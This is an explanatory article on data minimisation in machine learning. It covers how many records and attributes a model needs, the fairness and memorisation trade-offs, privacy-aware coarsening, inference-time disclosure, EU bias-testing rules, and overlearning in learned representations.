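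Suppose that for the hospital's disease model a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.10. With 100 patients' records, the error is 1/√100 + 0.10, or 20%. With 10,000 records it is 11.0%, and with 1,000,000 it is 10.1%. Going from 100 patients to 10,000 lowers the error by 9 percentage points, while adding another 990,000 lowers it by 0.9 points.

### Are 990,000 more people necessary?

As with the weather app, the number of patients whose records the hospital needs depends on its target error. It needs 10,000 patients to reach an error of 11% and a million to reach 10.1%, and it can't reach 10% with any number of patients.

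An improvement of 0.9 points means nine fewer wrong predictions for every 1,000 patients. A hospital that scores 5,000 patients a year would avoid 45 mistakes a year, or one for every 22,000 extra people's records. On the same curve, a national screening programme that scores ten million people would avoid 90,000 mistakes with the same records. The programme has a much better case for calling the records necessary, especially if a mistake means a missed cancer rather than a repeated blood test.

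Curves from real data can flatten in much the same way. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The challenge used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the people who had a child and raises fewer false alarms. Twelve teams used government registers of income, jobs, housing and family ties, with about 4 million people to train on. The best model scored 0.59. When the organisers retrained it on smaller random samples, it gained little from records beyond the first 100,000 or so, and it still scored 0.50 with only about a thousand people.

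Other teams used a survey with known outcomes for just 987 people in the training set, and their best model scored 0.76. Births were more common among the survey's respondents, which makes a high score easier to reach, but the score was still 0.63 after the organisers adjusted for this. On the same group of people, the register model did no better than the survey model. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children, which helped more on this task than millions of additional records. The answer is more intimate than most of what a tax office holds, so respondents give up some privacy by providing it. The organisers add that other methods, or richer attributes, might make better use of a large sample.

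### When to stop

The Dutch researchers could draw the whole curve because they already had everyone's records, but a controller that wants to collect fewer records has to predict the rest of the curve from its early part.

Medical researchers sometimes use a pilot study to estimate how many patients' records they need. As *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) explains, they fit a curve to the pilot data and read off the smallest number of patients predicted to reach a performance level set in advance. These predictions vary in accuracy, but they can work from very little data. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, the slope of the curve at 50 labelled images correlated strongly with the model's eventual performance. That study started with a foundation model, a large general model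 already trained on other data, so the figure of 50 images excludes the data used in that earlier training.

Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, turned the learning curve into a stopping rule that a controller can apply while it collects:

1. Collect a batch of data.
2. Train the model on samples of different sizes from everything collected so far, measure each version's error on a separate validation set, and fit a curve to the results.
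3. Calculate the slope of the curve at the current size, which is the predicted gain from one more record. Stop if the gain is below a threshold, and otherwise collect another batch.

On the hospital's curve, the slope at 10,000 patients is 0.00005 percentage points per patient. If the hospital sets its threshold at that slope, it stops collecting records at 10,000 patients. With a threshold ten times lower, it stops at about 46,000, and with one a hundred times lower, at about 215,000. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by asking users what they would accept, or by picking a value so small that users would not notice the difference.

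The rule works only if the fitted curve is accurate. Shanmugam and colleagues fit the curve in three pieces. In the first, the model has too little data to learn anything reliable. In the second, error falls steadily, and in the third, more data hardly helps. They tested the rule on four datasets of 500 to 5,000 users, using film ratings from MovieLens and business ratings from Google. The system collected individual ratings, chosen at random from all users, so the experiments don't show how many *people* a controller could leave out.

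The results below are for the larger Google dataset, with one threshold and batches of 2% of the available ratings. The correct stopping point is determined from the complete curve, which a real controller would not have.

| Method of predicting the gain | Share of ratings collected |
|---|---|
| Correct stopping point | 42% |
| Three-piece curve | 41% |
| Difference between the last two samples | 39% |
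| Single curve with a floor | 53% |
| Single curve without a floor | 62% |
| Single curve without a floor, fitted once at the start | 73% |
| Single curve that flattens exponentially | 25% |

The single curve with a floor, the formula from the hospital example, is useful for explaining diminishing returns, but a controller that relied on it here would have collected about a quarter more data than it should. Most of the points used to fit such a curve come from the stretch where error is still falling steadily, so the curve predicts that error will keep falling for longer than it does. Simply comparing the last two samples worked almost as well as the three-piece curve in this test, but it was much less reliable when the system chose ratings by a cleverer method than random selection.

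The three-piece curve has weaknesses too. Its stopping points were noisier on the smaller datasets, and with batches of 0.5% it stopped too early, at 30% instead of 35%. It also needs a validation set that is large enough and resembles the people who will use the system, so some data has to be collected just to decide whether to collect more.

A more basic problem is that some learning curves do not fall smoothly. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) computed curves for two dozen learning methods on a standard collection of 72 datasets. About 14% of the curves either rose somewhere or failed to show steadily diminishing returns, by more than noise would explain. Some rose to a peak and then fell, others got worse and never recovered, and a few stayed flat before suddenly improving. A controller that relied only on the slope would stop on the flat stretch and miss the improvement. Standard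 formulas also fitted the irregular curves far less well, with typical squared errors more than ten times as large.

For the main methods that combine many decision trees, 2% to 3% of the curves were irregular, compared with 28% for a basic neural network. Putting the network's inputs on a common scale removed most of its irregularities. A hospital with an ordinary table of patient data could therefore use a tree-based model, the kind that won both parts of the Dutch challenge, and trust its curve somewhat more.

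It helps to decide beforehand how accurate the curve's prediction has to be, as with the target itself. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), a study of motion-sensor data, fixed its tolerances before collecting any data. It then fitted curves to the first two points, the first three, and so on up to ten, to see how early a pilot study becomes reliable.

### Small average losses and large individual ones

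All these curves show average error, which can hide differences between people. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) had already examined this problem in recommender systems. It defines minimal data in two ways, depending on whether the system's purpose is read as improving the service on average or for each person. *Global* minimisation uses the smallest number of ratings per user that keeps the average loss of quality below a limit, and *per-user* minimisation applies the limit to every user.

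Their experiment shortened people's histories without reducing the number of people, but the same distinction applies to both kinds of reduction. They gave the system the full ratings of 70% of about 2,500 MovieLens users. For each remaining user, they set aside some ratings as a test and gave the system only 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 of that user's other ratings. They tried two recommendation algorithms and seven ways of choosing the ratings, such as taking the most recent or selecting at random.

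With seven random ratings per user, the system used only 10% of these users' available data. The better algorithm's typical error rose from 0.818 stars to 0.843, an increase of only 0.025. The other algorithm's error rose about four times as much. However, film ratings are fairly easy to predict. The scale runs from half a star to five stars, but 61% of the ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, so even a poor guess is rarely far off.

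Individual users could still lose substantially. Biega and colleagues tried to explain who lost most using six characteristics, including how many films a person had rated and how popular those films were. These explained at most about 10% of the variation for one algorithm and up to 40% for the other, with the higher figure reached only when the system used a person's most or least favourite films. A controller would therefore struggle to predict which users need to provide more data.

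In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) ran a newer test with a separate limit for each user. They looked for the smallest part of each person's history that kept the recommendations at a set percentage of their original quality, using data from Netflix, MovieLens and a music service. At 98% of the original quality, one algorithm needed between 49% and 67% of the data, depending on the dataset, and an older one needed between 16% and 49%. At 100%, the first algorithm needed 98% or 99% of the data, so accepting a 2% loss in quality reduced the data it needed by roughly a third to a half.

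Leysen and colleagues also found that people with long histories could usually give up a larger share of their data. For the first algorithm on Netflix data, users with the shortest histories needed 78% of their data to keep 99% of the original quality, while users with the longest needed 46%. Even people with equally long histories differed widely, perhaps because some have more varied tastes. A uniform cap will therefore allow more data than necessary for some users and too little for others.

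### Small groups need a larger share

These individual differences become a fairness problem when they correlate with group membership. Biega and colleagues warn that minimisation may hurt marginalised groups. A model serving the majority has many similar people to learn from, so each of them can disclose little. Members of a minority may have to disclose more to get equally good results, which leaves them with less privacy.

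Collecting fewer records can have a similar effect. Suppose 5% of the hospital's million patients belong to a minority in which the disease looks different, and the model can learn about each group only from that group's records. Each group then has its own learning curve, with the same a, b and c as before.

| Majority records | Minority records | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
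| 950,000 | 50,000 | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| 9,500 | 500 | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| 9,500 | 9,500 | 11.0% | 11.0% |

Going from a million patients to a random 10,000 raises the error by 0.9 points for the majority and 4 points for the minority. The average error rises by only about 1.1 points, so a hospital that monitors the average could easily miss the larger rise for the minority. In practice the gap would usually be smaller, because a disease rarely differs completely between groups and the model can learn something about one from the other.

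The hospital can apply its stopping rule to each group separately and keep collecting minority records until that group's curve flattens as well. The last row of the table shows the result. Both groups have an error of 11%, and the hospital needs 19,000 patients instead of a million. The GDPR's requirement that data be adequate supports this approach. Shanmugam and colleagues cite a tool for it, a 2020 system by Tae and Whang that uses learning curves to find which categories need more data for error rates to be equal.

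Fairness is therefore a good reason not to cut records at random, but only a weak reason to collect everyone's. Group thresholds have drawbacks, however. The hospital now has the records of 19% of its minority patients and only 1% of the others, which is close to the unequal burden that Biega and colleagues feared. It must also know which group each patient belongs to, and that information is often sensitive.

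Thresholds for individuals are much harder to set than thresholds for groups. When Shanmugam and colleagues fitted a curve for each user, they had few ratings per person to test it on, and the curves were very noisy. For about 20% of users, predictions got worse as the system collected more data. The three-piece curve assumes that more data never makes predictions worse, so it does not suit these users.

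### Choosing whose data to ask for

In the examples so far, the hospital chooses patients at random within each group. With *active learning*, it uses the current version of the model to decide whose data to request next, typically choosing the cases for which the model's predictions are least certain. According to Staab and colleagues, this protects the people the controller never asks, because their data stay with them.

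Requesting specific ratings instead of collecting them at random may only slightly reduce the amount of data needed. Shanmugam and colleagues tested two methods that request individual ratings. One of them, query by committee, has three algorithms predict each missing rating and requests the ratings on which they disagree most. On the Google data, with the same threshold as in the table of stopping points, the correct stopping point was 36% of the ratings for query by committee and 42% for both the other method and random collection.

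Active methods also took a large share of the data from a few users. Those users tended to get better predictions, so some might have agreed, but they were not asked. The methods did worse when the initial data came from only some of the users, as is common for a service still attracting new kinds of people. Shanmugam and colleagues recommend random collection for these reasons and because it gives smoother curves.

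The hospital would also need some data about a patient before it could measure the model's uncertainty about them. In the usual form of active learning, the controller already holds every candidate's predictors and requests only the missing label, such as a specialist's diagnosis. This saves the specialist's time, but the hospital still collects most of the data. To limit collection properly, it would have to choose patients using very little data, perhaps only their age and sex.

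*Data selection* has the same problem, but to a greater degree. Selection methods search an existing dataset for a subset that trains a model nearly as well as the whole, such as by removing duplicates and low-quality records or by finding a representative core. If the hospital collects a million patients' records and selects the best 10,000 for training, the cloud provider sees 990,000 fewer records, but the hospital has still collected all of them. Staab and colleagues point out that selection protects the stored data only if the hospital replaces the original database with the smaller one, and that it gives no protection during collection.

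The methods that Leysen and colleagues tested are also forms of selection, because they need a person's complete history to find the parts that aren't needed. For Netflix users with the longest histories, the most thorough method ran the recommender hundreds of thousands of times per person. Selection is more useful for deciding how much to collect in the next project. If the hospital finds that 10,000 well-chosen records are enough, it can hardly justify collecting a million again.

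### The people who remain

Collecting fewer people's records leaves the patients who remain as exposed as before, and even a very short record can single someone out. Biega and colleagues calculated how many films an attacker would need to know about to identify a user. The average was 1.55 films with up to 100 ratings per user, and it rose to only 2.02 when they kept three random ratings per user.

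Training on fewer people's records can also increase the risk to those people. If the cloud provider has enough computing time to process a million records, it can go through a million patients once or 10,000 patients a hundred times. Staab and colleagues note that using a smaller dataset with the same amount of computing means more repetition, which increases *memorisation*, the model's retention of training data in a form that someone can recover. Most of the evidence comes from language models. A literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in this field, and adds that larger models memorise after fewer repetitions.

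Memorisation seems to depend more on the number of repetitions than on the size of the dataset. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a language model given additional training on worked solutions to problems had memorised them almost perfectly after 16 passes through the data, whether there were 200 examples or 3,200. The provider could therefore reduce the risk of memorisation by making fewer passes. But the model kept getting better at its task until it had memorised nearly everything, so a developer who cares mainly about performance has a reason to keep training.

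A quick check may also miss the problem. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that a training example that doesn't appear in a model's single most likely answer may still come out if someone asks for many answers. The provider could instead add noise during training to limit what the model retains about any one patient. But training with noise takes more records to reach the same accuracy, so the hospital would have to collect more people's records to protect the first 10,000.

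## Limiting what is recorded about each person

Attribute reduction protects the people whose records the hospital does collect. It also applies at inference, when every new patient has to supply data, no matter how few people's records were used in training.

Suppose the hospital's disease model is a *decision tree*, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, and its only question about age is whether the patient is under 40. Patients aged 41 and 79 whose other answers match then get the same prediction. The hospital's form can replace the date of birth with a tick box for "under 40" without changing any prediction.

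Larger trees often use an attribute more than once. Suppose the tree first separates smokers from non-smokers, then splits the smokers at age 40 and the non-smokers at age 65. A paper form has to cover both cut points, so it offers three ranges: under 40, 40 to 64, and 65 or over. This still collects slightly more than the tree needs, because whether a non-smoker is 30 or 50 doesn't affect the prediction. An online form could ask about smoking first, then ask smokers only whether they are 40 or over and non-smokers only whether they are 65 or over.

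If the tree never splits on an attribute, the form can leave it out. Choosing which attributes to keep is called *feature selection*. Staab and colleagues note in their survey that it requires nothing of the people who supply the data. It can also remove many attributes. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Norwegian Tax Authority considered 500 variables for a system that detects tax errors and used only 30.

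However, feature selection can only keep or drop an attribute, even though the model often needs only a small part of it. The same paper describes a tax agency that was fined €2.75 million after using applicants' citizenship to detect childcare benefit fraud. A simpler attribute, whether the applicant was a resident, would have worked equally well.

### Coarse categories for an existing model

Few models are small trees whose cut points anyone can read. A neural network combines all its inputs in thousands of calculations, and its parameters give no obvious age ranges. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, get around this by training a tree to imitate the model:

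1. Run the existing model on a set of records and keep its predictions. These need not be the records it was trained on.
2. Grow a decision tree that reproduces the predictions, until all the records at each end point of the tree share one prediction.
3. List every cut point for each attribute. These become the boundaries of the ranges.
4. Replace each test record with a typical record from the same end point, run the original model on it, and count how many predictions stay the same.
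5. If more predictions survive than the controller requires, cut the tree back by one level, which merges some ranges, and test again. If too few survive, restore full detail to one attribute at a time, starting with the one whose coarsening hides the least information for the accuracy it costs.

Goldsteen and colleagues measure how much information a range hides by dividing its width by the width of the whole scale. On an age scale from 0 to 100, the range 20 to 30 scores 0.1, and leaving age out scores 1. They average these scores over all attributes and records.

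One test of the method used an American social survey and a neural network that predicts how happy people are in their marriages. The method dropped marital status and merged some of the answers about general happiness without changing any predictions. With 2% of predictions allowed to change, it also reduced race to two groups, work status to five groups and age to 54 ranges.

| | Original data | No predictions changed | 2% of predictions changed |
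|---|---|---|---|
| Information hidden (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.175 | 0.190 |
| Distinct records, out of 2,446 | 2,085 | 2,054 | 222 |
| Disclosure risk (1 = every record unique) | 0.788 | 0.771 | 0.047 |

Between the last two columns, the amount of hidden information barely changes while the disclosure risk falls by a factor of 16, so the width of the ranges is evidently a poor guide to privacy. Staab and colleagues show why with an attribute that has four possible values, two of which mean that a patient needs medication. Merging those two into one category and the other two into a second reveals exactly who needs medication. Pairing each of them with one of the harmless values reveals nothing about medication, even though both groupings hide the same amount of information by the width measure.

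The model itself was still trained on full details, so Goldsteen's method protects only new patients.

### A tree that takes privacy into account

To avoid this, Staab and colleagues choose the ranges before most of the collection begins. The hospital would gather a small, well-guarded set of complete records, use it to work out the ranges, and then ask everyone else only for ranges, for both training and inference. In a test on US census data, 3% of the records were enough to find ranges about as good as those from the full training set.

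They find the ranges with a *privacy-aware tree*. An ordinary tree chooses its splits so that the people in each group have the same outcome as far as possible. A common measure of this is *Gini impurity*, the chance that two random draws from a group differ. The privacy-aware tree also favours groups that are mixed in their personal attributes, so that someone who learns a person's group learns little else about them. The score of a group is

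score = (1 − α) × G(outcome) + α × (1 − average G(personal attributes))

where each G is a Gini impurity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a lower score is better. The controller sets α, the weight on privacy, between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose that sex is the only personal attribute. One group contains only women, all of whom fell ill. Another contains equal numbers of men and women, 90% of whom fell ill. In the all-female group both impurities are 0, so the score is α. In the mixed group the outcome impurity is 0.36 and the impurity for sex is 1, so the score is 0.36 × (1 − α). With α = 0, the all-female group has the better score because membership in it predicts illness perfectly. With α = 0.7, the scores are 0.7 and 0.108, so the mixed group has the better score.

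Staab and colleagues used α = 0.7 on census data to predict who has a job. The tree reduced the 196 possible values of the 16 attributes to 34 categories, and the model's error rose by one percentage point. Everyone aged 20 to 63 fell into the same age range, and 24 levels of education became roughly five. Ten of the attributes, including race and ancestry, did not need to be on the form.

They then simulated an attacker who steals the coarse records and tries to reconstruct the original values, having learned from some complete records how attributes are correlated. The attacker got 23% of the values wrong, compared with 27.5% for someone who ignored the stolen records and always guessed the most common value, so the theft improved the guesses by only 4.5 percentage points. For sex, the attacker was wrong 48% of the time, almost as often as someone tossing a coin.

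Extra detail hardly helped the attacker until the model reached an accuracy of about 80%, but beyond that point every gain in accuracy helped the attacker much more. A controller who has to justify a limit on detail could reasonably set it near such a point.

These figures are averages, and some people are at greater risk. When the attacker kept only the most confident guesses, the error rate fell considerably. Changing the questions on a form can also expose people. If a hospital first asks whether patients are under 40 and a year later asks whether they are under 50, anyone who obtains both sets of answers can pick out the patients in their forties.

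Rare combinations of answers can also single people out. With one set of 33 categories, 44 combinations each occurred only once among 223,531 people. With a coarser set of 19 categories, about 1,900 people shared the rarest combination. A controller could instead delete the rare records, but Staab and colleagues warn in their survey that this may disproportionately affect under-represented groups.

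### Asking for one more attribute at a time

A fixed form asks everyone for the same attributes, although many people's predictions are settled after the first few answers. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, illustrate this with a lender that approves a loan if

1.0 × job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income

is at least 0. All three attributes run from −1 to 1, and the lender already knows the applicant's job.

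Applicant A has a job score of 1. The other two attributes can lower the total by at most 1, so A gets the loan without disclosing anything more. Applicant B has a job score of −0.9, so the total could be between −1.9 and 0.1. If B discloses a location score of 1, the range shrinks to between −1.9 and −0.9. The lender can now refuse the loan without knowing B's income.

Tran and Fioretto call the disclosed attributes a *core feature set* if, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the decision would be the same whatever the undisclosed ones turned out to be. Here δ is the chance of error that the controller accepts. Their procedure searches for a small core feature set for each person:

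1. Use the attributes disclosed so far to estimate the likely values of the others, and from these the probability of each decision.
2. If one decision has a probability of at least 1 − δ, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, calculate for each undisclosed attribute how uncertain the decision would be, on average, once the person had answered. Ask for the attribute that leaves the least uncertainty, and go back to step 1.

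They measure uncertainty as *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no decision is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, about 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%, and 0 when the decision is certain. With δ = 0, the decision must hold for every possible value of the missing attributes. For a formula like the lender's, checking this takes only simple addition, as in the example.

In a test on bank customers with seven sensitive attributes, most people had to disclose fewer than two when the procedure allowed some error. Simple linear models like the lender's lost no accuracy when people disclosed less. With neural networks and δ = 0, people disclosed less than half of their sensitive attributes, and in the best case about a tenth, with a small loss of accuracy. With δ = 0.1, they needed to disclose only about 5%.

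Those savings are impressive, but in most of the tests they count trivial and intimate facts alike, because Tran and Fioretto picked the "sensitive" attributes at random. The procedure also relies on estimating what people have not disclosed, so a lender that accepts some error may have a fairly good idea of an applicant's income without ever asking for it. Borderline applicants must disclose the most, and Tran and Fioretto leave open whether some groups would bear more of that burden than others.

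The order of the questions also affects what people disclose. Goldsteen and colleagues suggest letting each person choose the order and adjusting the remaining ranges after every answer. Someone who would rather not give their age could answer everything else first, and might then only need to give a very wide age range.

### Deleting single entries from a table

A controller that already holds a complete table can be more selective still, for instance by keeping one patient's blood pressure and another patient's age. Ganesh, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, treat minimisation as the problem of deleting as many such entries as possible:

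minimise |B| subject to L(B) − L(full) ≤ d

B is a grid of the same shape as the table, with a 1 for every entry the controller keeps, and |B| is the number of 1s. L(B) is the error, measured on the complete data, of a model trained only on the kept entries. L(full) is the error of a model trained on everything, and d is the largest loss of performance the controller accepts.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a real dataset. A table of ten patients with ten attributes each has 100 entries, which gives about 10³⁰ possible grids, and testing each grid means training a model. Ganesh and colleagues therefore used approximations. The most successful on their banking data was an evolutionary algorithm, which kept only 18.75% of the entries with a 2% drop in accuracy, and 6.25% with a 5% drop.

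They ran this algorithm five times with different random starting conditions, each time keeping a quarter of the entries. No two runs shared more than about 26% of the entries they kept. This is a problem for the necessity test, because very different selections worked about equally well. A controller may be able to show that it needs some quarter of the table, but it would struggle to show that it needs any particular entry.

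Like data selection, this approach protects nobody at the point of collection, because the controller needs the complete table first.

### Why a smaller dataset may be no more private

Ganesh and colleagues tested their reduced datasets against two attacks. In *re-identification*, the attacker has a person's original record and looks for the matching row in the reduced table. The attacker ranks the rows by similarity and scores 1 if the right row comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. In *reconstruction*, the attacker fills in the deleted entries using averages and correlations from public data of the same kind.

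On 1,797 images of handwritten digits, the average re-identification score stayed close to 1 for most methods even after they deleted about 80% of the data, because a fifth of the pixels is enough to tell one image from another. Feature selection did badly on both the digits and the banking data because the attributes it kept could identify people by themselves. Deleting whole records at random reduced the risk roughly in proportion to the amount of data deleted, since a person whose record has been removed can't be found in the table.

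Reconstruction remained a significant risk even at the smallest sizes. The digits were harder than the banking data to protect against re-identification but easier to protect against reconstruction.

Reconstruction works because attributes are correlated. Suppose the hospital deletes its patients' weights but keeps their waist measurements. The average weight is 75 kg with a standard deviation of 15 kg, and the correlation between weight and waist is 0.9. For a patient whose waist is two standard deviations above average, the attacker's best estimate of the weight is

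75 + 0.9 × 2 × 15 = 102 kg

with a typical error of 15 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 6.5 kg. Without the waist measurement, the attacker could only guess 75 kg, with a typical error of 15 kg.

The correlation is probably also why the hospital could delete the weights. A model can do without an attribute that is unrelated to the disease or one that the remaining attributes largely duplicate. Deleting a duplicate has little effect on the model's accuracy, but it also does little to stop an attacker from inferring the deleted value. An algorithm that selects entries only by how little the model needs them therefore tends to select many that anyone could fill in again.

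Ganesh and colleagues propose a simple correction, which is to give each attribute a privacy score and add it, with an adjustable weight, to the algorithm's criterion for keeping an entry. The score penalises attributes with many distinct values, such as phone numbers, when the aim is to prevent re-identification, and attributes that correlate strongly with the others when the aim is to prevent reconstruction. On the digits, a moderate weight cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy, and reduced the reconstruction risk by less. Doubling that weight gave a worse trade-off, though still a better one than ignoring privacy.

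### Testing for leakage in video

Because a camera image has no fields, such as age, to coarsen, a developer can instead convert it into a learned representation or remove frames and detail from the video itself. Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Only What's Necessary*, took the second approach with systems that detect unusual events in surveillance video, and treated privacy leakage as a separate criterion.

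They reduced the videos in several ways, such as keeping only every fifth frame, blurring the people, masking them completely, or removing the background. For each version, they trained one model to detect unusual events and another to recognise private attributes such as gender and skin tone. They measured detection by the *AUC*, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. They measured leakage by how well the second model recognised the private attributes.

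| Version of the video | Detection (Avenue dataset) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0% | 70.2% |
| Every fifth frame | 77.1% | 69.0% |
| People blurred | 75.6% | 62.4% |
| People masked | 68.4% | 59.1% |
| Background removed | 50.6% | 68.2% |
| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 73.9% | 61.4% |

Removing the background deleted a lot of data and made the detector useless, yet left nearly all the leakage. Someone following a rule that simply favoured less data could have chosen this method. Dropping four out of every five frames also did little to protect privacy, because the remaining frames still show what people look like.

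To choose between versions, Aslam and colleagues first discarded every version that another one matched or beat on detection and on both measures of leakage. The remaining versions are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other version does better on one criterion without doing worse on another. They then ranked the versions by closeness to an ideal combination of good detection and low leakage, and by a weighted score. Keeping every fifth frame and blurring the people came out as the best compromise.

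The system lost about nine points of detection on this dataset, and the second model could still recover many private attributes. A railway that uses it to spot people on the tracks might reject that trade-off, while a shopping centre might accept it. The leakage figures also come from a separate collection of videos, because the surveillance datasets have no labels for private attributes. Software has to find people in the original image before it can blur them, so the unblurred video exists at least briefly. It matters a lot whether this happens inside the camera or on the company's servers.

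### When a fairness test needs sensitive data

The methods above would often remove race or ethnicity, as the privacy-aware tree did for the employment model. But a hospital that doesn't know its patients' ethnicity cannot easily check whether its disease model makes more mistakes for some ethnic groups than others. Leaving ethnicity out of the model also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since postcodes or medical histories may correlate with it.

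European law sharpens this conflict, because the GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Van Bekkum (2024) analysed this exception in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. It covered only the providers of "high-risk" systems, who have the strictest duties under the Act.

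The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. Outside the duties on high-risk providers, it permits bias testing without requiring it, and only for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The processing must be "strictly necessary", and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

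- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect them, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
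- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The GDPR's other requirements still apply. In effect, the exception relaxes the limit on collecting sensitive data but strictly limits access to it, so least privilege provides much of the protection that minimisation would otherwise provide.

Few people object to the aim, but there was disagreement about extending the exception. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), a privacy practitioner's article published on ztfr.eu before the final text, describes the debate. Supporters pointed out that bias also occurs outside high-risk systems, and that the organisation using a system often sees its effects on people better than the developer does. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can shut a group out of a public service.

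Critics feared that a narrow exception would gradually make it normal to process sensitive data in almost any AI system. They also objected to the European Commission's proposal to require that the data be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommended keeping strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that lawmakers restored the stricter test. The exception still has the wide scope its supporters wanted.

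The supporters have the better case on scope, since a biased permit system does the same harm whether or not the law classifies it as high-risk. But the critics' worry about volume is reasonable, and record reduction can help because a fairness test does not need everybody's ethnicity. If the hospital's model is wrong for about 11% of patients, a random sample of roughly 420 people from each group is enough to estimate that group's error rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. It would be hard to argue that recording the ethnicity of a million patients is strictly necessary for such a test.

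The hospital would still have to find those 420 people. If it asks for volunteers, those who agree may differ from those who refuse, perhaps because people who have experienced discrimination are less willing to disclose their ethnicity. Under the deletion rule, a hospital that retrains its model every year may also have to collect the sensitive data again each time, because a model that treats groups equally this year may not do so after it is retrained on new patients.

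## Sharing only the features a task needs

A photograph of a face has no separate fields, such as age, that could be coarsened, and nobody can say in advance which of its details an identity check needs. One proposed solution is to use a model to select them. In *model partitioning*, a phone runs the first layers of a neural network, which turn the photograph into a list of numbers called a representation. The phone keeps the photograph and sends only the representation to the service provider, which runs the remaining layers to check whether the face matches.

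Ideally, the representation would work for the identity check and be useless for anything else, so the provider couldn't use it to infer the person's race or state of health. Stadler and colleagues trace this hope through several papers on what researchers call *least-privilege learning*. (The phrase has since acquired another meaning. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, restrict how much of a language model's internal computation each request can use, which limits what the model can do.)

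### A gender classifier also learns race

Ordinary training does not produce representations limited to the features a task needs. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained models for simple tasks, then acted as a provider who sees only the last layer's representation. Their attacker has some examples with known attributes, runs them through the same first layers, and trains a second model to predict the attribute from the resulting representations.

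On one set of 23,000 face photographs, the main model learned to tell men from women. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in these data, so race could hardly have helped with the task. The attacker nevertheless identified race correctly 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common one. The other tasks gave similar results:

| Task of the model | Attribute the attacker wants | Guessing | From the representation |
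|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 43% | 62% |
| Gender from a face | Which of 500 people it is | 1% | 34% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1% | 31% |
| Risk of death from medical records | Age group | 16% | 33% |
| Author's age from a tweet | Which of 151 authors | 7% | 38% |

Song and Shmatikov call this *overlearning*. The lower layers of a network learn general features, such as edges and textures, early in training. Song and Shmatikov found that these layers were similar in a model trained to predict gender and one trained to predict race. They suspect that varied training data make the effect stronger. With the same number of photographs, a gender classifier trained on 500 people's faces moved further from its random starting point than one trained on 50 people's faces.

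The same thing happens during training when several organisations build a model together by exchanging updates to it instead of data. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) let one of two participants inspect the other's updates to a gender classifier. That participant could identify without error which batches of photographs showed people in sunglasses. In another test, the participants trained a model to predict star ratings from reviews of doctors, and the updates revealed the doctors' specialties. Melis and colleagues suggested that techniques for learning only the relevant features might lead to "least-privilege" models.

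### Training a model to hide an attribute

The obvious remedy is *attribute censoring*, which trains a model to do its task while hiding a chosen attribute. This usually involves a second network, the adversary, which learns to infer the attribute from the main model's representation. The main model learns to prevent this without losing too much accuracy on its task.

In Song and Shmatikov's tests, censoring helped somewhat. It reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 62% to 53%, and the model still recognised gender 90% of the time. On tweets, however, the model's accuracy at its own task dropped from 76% to 58%, while the attacker's accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 38% to 34%. Stronger censoring mostly made the results worse. An attacker can also undo part of the censoring by training a small network to convert censored representations back into something like uncensored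 ones. This raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 53% to 59%.

Developers can easily overestimate how well censoring works. An earlier paper reported much better protection, but it tested the representation with a simpler attacker than the one used in training. A model may learn to hide an attribute from one adversary while another can still recover it.

Censoring also requires a list of attributes to hide, with examples of each in the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. An attacker could still use the models' representations to tell four races apart about 61% of the time, almost as often as with a model trained on all four. For purpose limitation, this means a company cannot list everything its model has learned to recognise. Song and Shmatikov conclude that regulators should focus on how organisations use models.

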